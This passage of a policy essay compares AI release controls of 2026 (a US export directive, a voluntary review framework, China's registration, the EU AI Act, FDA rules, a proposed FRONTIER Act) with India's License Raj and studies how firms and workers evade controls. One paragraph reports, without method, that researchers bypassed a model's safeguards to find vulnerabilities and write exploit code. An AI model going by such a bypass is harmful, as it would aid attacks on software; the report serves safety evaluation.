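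Users gained some privacy. Before GDPR, about 50% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location. Afterwards about 44% did, though part of this fall continued an earlier trend. The researchers valued the gain at between $1.13 and $11.25 a year for each user, against a loss of $28.74. If an app's success is partly predictable, the loss would be nearer $16, much closer to the top of the range for the privacy gain. The researchers had little confidence in their dollar estimates, and their figure for the gain covers only the permissions that apps requested, not the rights GDPR gave people to see and delete their data.

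Studies of established firms find a smaller burden. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) compares European firms with similar American ones. It finds that the Europeans behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive, but that the law barely raised their production costs. This is consistent with the app study, because a firm that already makes money can absorb a small rise in costs, while a developer with an untested app may decide not to go ahead.

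### When established firms lobby for barriers

Economists usually study one rule at a time, which gives little idea of how often such barriers arise or why. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2009) looked for a general pattern in the spread of 20 technologies across 23 countries over two centuries. They proposed that a new technology provokes more resistance when it threatens an existing one than when it replaces nothing. An owner of sailing ships, for example, has reason to lobby against steamships.

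Some political institutions should make it harder for such lobbies to win protection. If lobbying matters, these institutions should speed up the adoption of technologies with a close predecessor more than those without one. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern for each institution they tested, and the differences were large. Unlike a simple comparison of countries, their design largely cancels out anything that makes a country adopt all technologies quickly, such as wealth or schooling. But they inferred lobbying from the pattern rather than observing it, and their results don't give the length of a typical delay or the value of what consumers lost.

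The loss is temporary if the barrier eventually falls, though a country can spend decades behind the others. Barriers meant to protect established firms do not in themselves make anyone safer. Firms can also lobby against rivals through rules that do have a public purpose. Hausman notes that competitors have an incentive to stop or delay a new telephone service, and that consumers wait while regulators sort through their objections. He thinks the FCC might have taken even longer over mobile phones if other countries had not started first.

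### What makes a rule costly

The harm from approval delays grows faster than their length. A short delay loses the benefits of the missed months, while a long one can make firms stop investing. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* reports that approvals for new foods taking 12–18 months still left companies with an average return of about 21%, within their usual target of 15–25%. For genetically modified crops, it cites a finding that companies suspended further investment when decisions took longer than six years.

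The broader an approval rule is, the more products it covers before anyone knows their worth. Indiana regulators approved new telephone services one by one until the state moved to a looser system. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found that the telephone company in the study then created services three times as fast and that approval delays almost disappeared. Broad rules do the most harm in markets such as apps, where new firms drive innovation and nobody can predict the winners. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that detailed rules in such markets can lock in existing technologies. It adds that overly weak rules may impose costs without changing how firms behave.

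Not knowing what a regulator will require can also hurt firms more than the requirement itself. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* calls the link between uncertainty and lower investment one of the clearest findings in this literature, and reports that it is strongest for small firms. Even discussing future rules can slow innovation. After the FDA issued a report in 2007 on how it might regulate nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to treat disease, research on the newest topics took longer to reach practical use, according to *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?*. Stern's result on published guidelines suggests that regulators can reduce this harm without lowering their standards.

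Consumers lose less from a delay when they have good substitutes, as Hausman's estimates for two telephone services illustrate. Voice mail from the local telephone companies reached customers five to seven years late, after the FCC refused AT&T's application in 1981 and a court then barred the companies from offering it. Many households already had answering machines as a substitute. If the demand curve is a straight line, yearly surplus equals customers' spending divided by twice the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises 1%. That percentage was 1.61 for voice mail and 0.51 for mobile phones, so each dollar of spending yielded about 31 cents of surplus for voice mail and 98 cents for mobile service. The loss estimated in the app study also depends on substitutes. If apps had been much easier to replace with one another than Janßen and colleagues estimated, the long-run loss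 in their model would have been 13% instead of 32%.

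## Which controls on AI resemble past licensing

Some governments require firms to get approval before releasing certain AI products, as India did with factories. Others let firms go ahead and penalise those that break a rule. China's registration of AI services and American approval of medical AI require permission in advance, while the European Union's AI Act relies mostly on duties and penalties. The United States has no general licensing law for AI, but under its improvised controls on the most advanced models in 2026, officials had wide discretion, published no criteria and set no firm deadlines, much as they did under India's License Raj.

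The table compares these controls, and a bill before the US Congress, with India's licensing.

| Control | What needs permission | Who decides | Criteria | Time taken | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License Raj, 1951–91 | Opening or substantially expanding a large factory, or making a new article | A committee of officials | Mainly whether existing capacity met forecast demand | Some licensed projects waited over a year for import clearance | The factory stays closed |
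| US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Any use by foreign nationals | Commerce Department | Unpublished | Lifted after 18 days | The ban continues |
| US request on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Nothing by law, but the government vetted early customers | White House offices | Unpublished | 13 days of limited release | The developer may release |
| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | Nothing by law | Several officials; the NSA director decides which models qualify | Classified tests, undefined terms | Up to 30 days, then a period with trusted partners | The developer may release |
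| China's registration, since 2023 | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Cyberspace Administration | Published tests of data and answers | No set limit for the safety assessment | The service stays closed to the public |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually nothing | The provider, then national authorities | Published requirements | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | The provider may sell |
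| US medical AI | Selling the device | Food and Drug Administration | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Targets of 90 to 150 days | The device stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Nothing in advance | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days | The model stays available |

The last column shows who loses when officials delay. If a product needs approval, officials block it by not acting, as the FCC did with mobile phones, but if a restriction expires unless they renew it, their inaction lets the product through.

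### The American controls of 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. Agencies would run classified tests of models' cybersecurity abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

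The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before general release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

The order also states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing. The government still used other laws to restrict access to two models. On June 9 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government directive received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working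 for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the directive. Its most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but none had been as broad as this one. A licence was "no longer required" to export the models under the department's notice lifting the restriction, which is quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The United States therefore had a licensing requirement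 in the literal sense for two AI models during those 18 days, since it forbade exporting them without government permission.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it adds that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If the tests were right, the shutdown denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. The shutdown led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks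 more harmless coding requests than before, so it still affected users after the models returned.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic also promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign staff to joint research. Bove suggests that the company's plan to sell shares to the public gave it a reason to cooperate, because investors would worry that the government could turn its models off again. Fable 5.1 became generally available on September 1, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Fable 5.2 followed in November.

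The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more informally. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the first such request before a launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. The limited release began on June 26, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad one to July 9. The government may have caused less than 13 days of delay, since OpenAI was also planning two more weeks of security testing by people before the full launch.

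OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. But refusing would have been risky, because the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, called the result an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Companies also had no published way to appeal.

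Ball's description fits the June 12 directive well, but it fits the treatment of GPT-5.6 only if OpenAI could not realistically have refused. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, argues that voluntary review is the most the president can impose without Congress, because no existing law clearly lets the government compel developers to submit models. That may be right, but the government evidently believed it could stop foreigners from using a model, and in practice this stopped everyone from using it.

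### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies on August 4 and did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A mix of officials conducts the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

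Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing near-final models is more realistic, since safeguards often change late in development, but it also makes delay more likely. A company could keep working while the government examined an early version, but a month-long review of a finished model could keep it from customers for that month.

Smaller developers disagree about whether the framework helps or hurts them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that leaving out open-weight models could help companies catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. But some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the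 arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, also objected to keeping the rules secret, arguing that a safety rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

Keeping the criteria secret may also lengthen reviews, as the lack of published guidelines did for medical devices. AI developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, but they cannot prepare for criteria they have not seen.

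### Registration in China

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, a chatbot needs the regulator's acceptance before it can open to the public. The measures do not cover systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in China, so a manufacturer can use an unregistered model in its own factory.

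The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Local offices had also recorded 105 applications, mostly built on models already registered, which spared their developers the full process. The regulator registered 238 of the 302 services in 2024, or about 20 a month. India issued about 17 industrial licences a month under its first five-year plan and 80 under its second.

Waiting times are harder to establish. The algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to process a complete filing, but the 2023 measures set no time limit for the safety assessment. The search company Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot on March 16, 2023 and opened it to the public five and a half months later, on August 31. That gap is a poor measure of the usual wait, because the rules took effect two weeks before the chatbot opened and Baidu was still improving it in the meantime.

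China's criteria are more explicit than the American ones. Under a technical standard from February 2024, testers must find at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of those that it should. The 5% limit discourages developers from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. But the standard's list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values", a phrase that officials can interpret broadly. The rules therefore serve political control as well as safety, and not all the losses they cause can be attributed to making AI safer.

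### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets companies put most AI systems on the market without official permission. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. For most high-risk uses, they check their own compliance and declare that the system meets the requirements before putting it on the market. National authorities can investigate later and order a provider to withdraw a system. Outside bodies must assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices.

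The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and cooperate with regulators since August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and must then assess and reduce the risks. The developer does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

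The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards providers needed were late, and the EU moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement reduces the direct burden for now, though it may also lengthen the period when firms know strict rules are coming but not exactly how to comply. Companies could respond by cancelling launches before the rules take effect, as app developers may have done before GDPR.

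### Medical AI

Medical device regulation, like Indian licensing, requires companies to get permission first. In the United States, a company may not sell AI software that diagnoses disease until the FDA clears it, unless the software is exempt. For most AI devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide these cases in 90 days, and cases involving new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices in 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. By mid-2025 the agency had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images.

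The FDA's process is hardest on the first device of its kind, as Stern found. Later devices are easier to get through because their makers can compare them with an existing product. In India, by contrast, an existing product could keep a newcomer out.

Updating AI is particularly difficult under these rules because a developer may want to retrain software every few months, and a significant change normally requires a new FDA clearance. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, which the company can then make without applying again. India's rules in the 1960s required a separate licence for each new product, which is closer to the normal American requirement.

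The FDA's authority depends on a product's intended use. A general chatbot can answer questions about symptoms without clearance if its developer does not market it as a medical device. Approval therefore slows specialised products more than it slows the use of AI for medical advice.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed replacing the improvised American controls with a law. They introduced the bill on July 23, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Progress in Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

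The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks no later than its release, and must report serious safety incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
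- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verifier to assess their safety measures continuously.

The government would license the verifiers rather than the models. A shortage of verifiers could still cause trouble, as slow certification has for European medical device makers, but developers would not have to wait for a certificate before releasing a model. Developers that broke these rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

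The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, to which the model materially contributes in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

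These safeguards would make suspensions more predictable but not necessarily shorter. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, compared with 18 days of controls on Fable. But the government would probably have struggled to justify the Fable order under the bill. An order based on fear of a cyberweapon requires that the model provide help that is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic's tests suggested that other models could do the same work.

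Federal officials could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. They might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival. How far the bill would prevent another secret order therefore depends on how courts read that limit.

### A waiting period before AI builds its successors

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of control, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. This would slow development more than deployment, because it restricts what the developer does with the model rather than who can buy it. Customers would be affected later, when the next model arrived behind schedule.

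A fixed wait leaves officials less discretion than a licence does, because it ends on a known date. Someone would still have to decide whether a model is much more capable, and that judgement could become as contested as the NSA's classified threshold. The loss from waiting would depend on how much of the research the new model would otherwise have done.

The August framework may already restrict internal use. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the company's own staff, but it could instead mean government reviewers, because the executive order requires protections against insiders who might steal a model. If Nolan is right, a review meant to control release would also slow development for up to a month.

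### How far the comparison with the License Raj holds

Like the License Raj, the American controls rely on official discretion, but they are less predictable in one respect. An Indian manufacturer could count its workers and check its assets to learn whether it needed a licence, while an AI developer cannot tell for itself whether a model will pass a classified threshold. Case-by-case bargaining also rewards firms with good access to officials, which is how rent-seeking begins. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power for joint testing may well improve safety, but a small developer could not match it.

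India's committee protected existing producers by refusing newcomers, and easier entry accounted for most of the productivity gain that Chari estimated. The American framework provides for review of the leading developers but leaves most of their smaller competitors alone. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it targets only a "handful" of companies. These controls would therefore do little of the harm that Chari measured, unless the thresholds stayed fixed while training costs fell and more newcomers crossed them. So far, the controls have more clearly favored established customers. When Mythos returned, more than 100 American companies and agencies got it first, while their foreign competitors waited.

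None of the AI controls in the table limits output as India's licences did. A developer can sell a cleared model to as many customers as it can serve. The GPT-5.6 preview did limit the number of customers, but only for two weeks. So the delays to mobile phones, drugs and medical devices are usually better guides to the cost of AI controls than India's licensing.

The aims differ too. Indian officials asked whether the country needed another factory, so a good substitute was a reason to refuse one. For a safety regulator, who is concerned with harm, a good substitute can be a reason to allow a product. Anthropic made this argument when it pointed out that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. A safety aim doesn't reduce the output lost during a delay, but the delay may prevent harm.

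India's controls also expanded after licensing began, from guiding investment to limiting what each factory could make. The American controls have already gone from a voluntary review of cybersecurity risks to a ban on foreign users. A law with fixed definitions and expiry dates would make such expansion harder, though officials could still use export controls or other powers outside that law.

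## How firms and governments get around controls

Controls can slow AI only to the extent that firms and users stay within their reach. Leakage is the share of a controlled activity that continues outside the rules through evasion, exemption or relocation. It reduces both a control's drag on growth and the protection it provides. Researchers have partly measured leakage in India, France and Italy. Surveys suggest that a third to a half of workers use AI in ways their employers have not approved or do not oversee. Open-weight models limit what one country can withhold, since the best of them were only about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026.

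Suppose a country bans an AI service that would add $100 million to output and cause $40 million of harm each year. If 30% of the use continues, the ban costs $70 million in lost output. It prevents 70% of the harm, or $28 million, if the people who get around it are typical users. If they account for half of the harm, the ban prevents only $20 million. The second case is probably more common with dangerous technologies, because a criminal has more to gain from a banned tool than a hospital does and less to lose by breaking the rule.

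Evasion also uses up resources, because people spend time looking for ways around a rule and owners keep companies small or hidden instead of letting them grow. If the evaders in the example spend $5 million worth of time on it, the total cost of the ban rises to $75 million with no gain in safety.

### Indian factories outside the rules

Firms got around Indian licensing mostly by producing more in their licensed factories than they were allowed to. Few firms seem to have stayed small to avoid needing a licence, and the amount that firms produced under other companies' licences is unknown.

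This leakage affects how to read Chari's estimate that productivity rose 22% in the industries freed from licensing in 1985. If the government's survey had already counted the illegal output, the gain doesn't include it, and the estimate shows how much licensing held back productivity despite the leakage. If factories had hidden that output from the survey, part of the measured gain was existing production that firms could now report.

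The separate policy of reserving products for small plants gave firms a stronger reason to stay small, but it had many gaps. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas found no clear criterion in official documents for choosing the products. The list included cotton and wool socks but no linen, jute or hemp clothing, and steel tables but not wooden or plastic ones. A large company could therefore lawfully serve some of the same customers by changing the material.

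Their model allows for this response by letting the best managers move to unreserved products. If the size limits are mild and the reserved sector is small, these moves can leave national output unchanged. India's limits were not mild, and in the model, ending reservation raises output per worker by 123% among the reserved goods, reduces the number of manufacturing plants by 12%, and makes the average plant 10% larger. Avoidance reduced the harm from the policy, but much of the harm remained.

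García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas also combined two plant datasets to include the smallest plants, and found that Indian manufacturing was much more tilted towards tiny producers than earlier work had suggested. The controls did not cause all of this. Small plants also got tax exemptions and cheap loans, and some people may have started workshops because they lived too far from a factory to work in one.

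### French firms that stay below 50 employees

French labour law makes it easier to measure what firms lose by staying small. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. France has an unusually large number of firms just below this threshold.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied how this affects invention. (Aghion also worked on the study of Indian labour law.) They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Because firms near the limit could differ from others for many reasons, Aghion and his colleagues also looked at what happened when demand grew in foreign markets where a firm already exported. Firms usually innovated more, but those just below the limit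 responded much less.

They then fitted a growth model to the data. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7%, which lowers growth from 1.7% a year to 1.6%. Consumers lose the equivalent of at least 2.2% of their consumption, about double the estimates from studies that left out innovation. Most of this loss comes from reduced innovation at firms larger than those clustered at 49 employees, and only a small part from the rules making firms fewer or smaller.

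The rules reduced only small improvements. The researchers found no negative effect on patents that later inventors cited often or whose text was unusually novel. They argue that a firm willing to cross the limit wants to end up far beyond it, so a big invention is still worth pursuing. Similarly, an AI rule that applies above a certain size may do less damage to breakthroughs than to the many small adaptations through which the technology spreads.

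Some French firms may under-report their size to stay below the thresholds at which regulations apply, a practice studied in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022). A firm that hides employees can keep growing, so the economy loses less, but its workers go without the works council and safety committee that the rules require.

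Clusters of firms just below a size limit, like the one in France, are often hard to see in other countries. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen attribute the difference to France's many inspectors and strong unions, which make the rules above the limit harder to ignore. A weakly enforced rule therefore looks less harmful to growth partly because fewer firms obey it. AI rules that begin at a certain size also give companies a reason to stay below it, though the FRONTIER Act's thresholds are so high that few companies are near them.

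### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy law, and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Governments rarely block a popular AI tool in one country overnight and then restore it, so researchers used the ban as a natural experiment. Several measured its effect on programmers, whose work on the code-sharing site GitHub is public and timestamped.

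The first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban discussed here, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of their software fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Google's index of searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher on the first working day than expected without the ban. Use of one type of connection to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that output fell because programmers were busy getting around the ban.

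The 50% figure depended on very few people. The Italian group had about 960 users, and about 23 of them would publish a new version on a normal day, so the fall amounts to a dozen or so fewer people a day. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

The same two economists replaced the study a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users to compare the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, except that an Italian user's chance of resolving a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to record some work in the first two days of the ban. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's faulty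 answers had been slowing novices down, but they could not rule out that it had simply distracted them.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found that productivity fell 6.4% without ChatGPT. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban, and four weeks after it. It measured productivity by counting new projects, code contributions and proposed changes. Use of new programming languages fell 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software work goes through cycles of design, writing and testing, so a few days are too short to show the effect. That objection is reasonable, and it makes their estimate the better guide to a lasting ban. Both studies rely on one event in one country, so anything else that changed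 for Italian programmers that April would affect the results.

Both estimates are harder to interpret because programmers could still use GitHub's own coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and some got around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it probably hadn't changed their results much. If they are wrong, the loss from a ban that nobody could evade would have been larger than 6.4%. Their estimate is also for the chatbots of 2023, and losing access to today's far more capable models would probably hurt programmers much more.

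The ban did little to protect people who evaded it, since they kept using the same service with the same privacy problems. But it did get a response from OpenAI. Even a ban that people evade can give a regulator bargaining power if the company wants to serve the country openly.

### Unapproved AI at work

Employers restrict AI tools too, and workers often use them anyway. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of ways to find such use on company computers, cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 58% regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

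Newer surveys give figures for unapproved AI use from a third to three quarters, largely because they ask about different things. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports on a survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations by the computer maker Lenovo in December 2025 and January 2026, which found that up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department. In October, *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) put the share who use unapproved tools every month at half. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* has the highest figure, 76%, from a survey of 1,020 employees in May 2026. But that survey counted any tool that workers had found for themselves, and 41% of workers said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, so many of those counted were breaking no rule.

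An MIT study found that 40% of companies had bought AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work (Fortune, 2025). The study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error.

Workers take these risks because they expect to be more productive. A study of blind and low-vision software professionals, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), interviewed some whose employers had banned all use of generative AI. Three participants used it on their own laptops, and one described having to choose between using it secretly and working more slowly than colleagues. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" when it seemed to improve the work. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're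 paying* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a finding by the consulting firm Deloitte that some workers buy AI tools with their own money. Many also keep their use secret because they worry that managers will decide AI can do their jobs.

Employers keep much of the benefit of this hidden use but lose much of the protection that controls provide. The MIT study found that it often gave better returns than official AI projects. According to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, unapproved use through personal accounts makes it harder for organisations to see and audit what happens to their data. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM report in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more where such use was common, although organisations that fail to control AI may also have weaker security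 in general.

These workers were evading their employers' rules, not the law, and the tools they used were lawfully on sale. A control on supply can take the tool off the market, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June and employees could no longer buy it even with their own money. The surveys are good evidence that workers will evade rules about how they use AI, but weak evidence about controls on which models a company may release.

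### Exemptions, relocation and differing state rules

Governments also weaken their own controls. India raised its exemption limits many times before it abolished licensing, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect. Governments may do this because a rule turns out to be impractical, firms lobby, or other countries are attracting investment.

Some governments limit an exemption to one area. In 1965 India opened an export zone at Kandla, where factories that sold abroad could import parts duty-free while strict import controls applied elsewhere. A free zone lets a government keep some control over who escapes the general rule and attach conditions that an evader would ignore. But firms may move into the zone to do what they would have done anyway, in which case the government gives up the rule's protection without gaining any growth.

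A company can avoid a country's rules without moving its offices by no longer selling there. GovAI found that some models reached Europe late or never, which could partly reflect such decisions. When a company withholds a model from Europe, people elsewhere still get it, so most of the loss falls on Europeans, and Europe is safer only from risks that come from local use.

Export controls can also push other countries to build substitutes. Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the Indian software company Infosys, had wanted India to lead the world in finding uses for AI rather than in building models. Three days after the American order against Fable and Mythos, Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported that the restriction had given weight to a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of the Indian developer Sarvam AI.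 If India and other countries develop their own models in response, future American controls will affect fewer users.

Some US state lawmakers want rules that reach beyond their borders. The Cato Institute (2026) cites a New York bill that, as first drafted, would have imposed transparency requirements on AI developers nationwide. Its sponsor said it was needed to keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world safe". Cato argues for limiting this use of state power because it restricts people who cannot vote in New York.

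The economist Patrick McLaughlin, who helped produce the 0.8-point estimate of American regulatory drag, calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem". In the Hoover Institution's October podcast *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), he compared state AI rules to the tolls that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

A simple model that goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot explains why many toll collectors can do more damage than one. Suppose that 100 ships would use a river if it were free, and that each extra coin in tolls keeps one ship away. A single ruler maximizes revenue by charging 50 coins, and 50 ships sail. If two rulers each control a stretch, each ignores the revenue the other loses when traffic falls. They charge about 33 coins each, or 67 in total, and 33 ships sail. With 50 rulers, the tolls add up to 98 coins and only two ships sail, which leaves both the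 shippers and the rulers as a group worse off than under a single ruler.

Unlike a toll collector, a state earns nothing from an AI developer's compliance costs, so it has less reason to keep adding to them. Compliance with one state's rules can also count towards another's. If New York and California both require a published safety plan, a developer can write one plan for both. State rules are most like tolls when they conflict, or when each state requires its own audit, form or approval. The size of the tollbooth problem therefore depends more on how similar the rules are than on how many states have them.

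### Open-weight models

Governments cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so open-weight models limit how long controls on closed models can hold users back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

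Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may better measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

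The gap has narrowed considerably since 2023. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and open models took until July 2024 to match it, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a government can delay access to new abilities. If open models are three months behind, holding back a closed model for one month makes users wait one month. If the government holds it back for a year, anyone who can run an open model gets similar abilities after about three months, or up to ten on the longest estimate, which comes from private tests. The 18-day ban on Fable was far too short for open models to catch up.

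The lag could grow if governments slowed the closed models, because open developers learn from what the leaders release and sometimes train on the leaders' answers. Running a large open model also takes a lot of computing power. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July because demand exceeded its capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). But it planned to publish the model's weights by July 27, so that other organisations could run it on their own machines even if Moonshot remained short of computing power.

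### When controls hold

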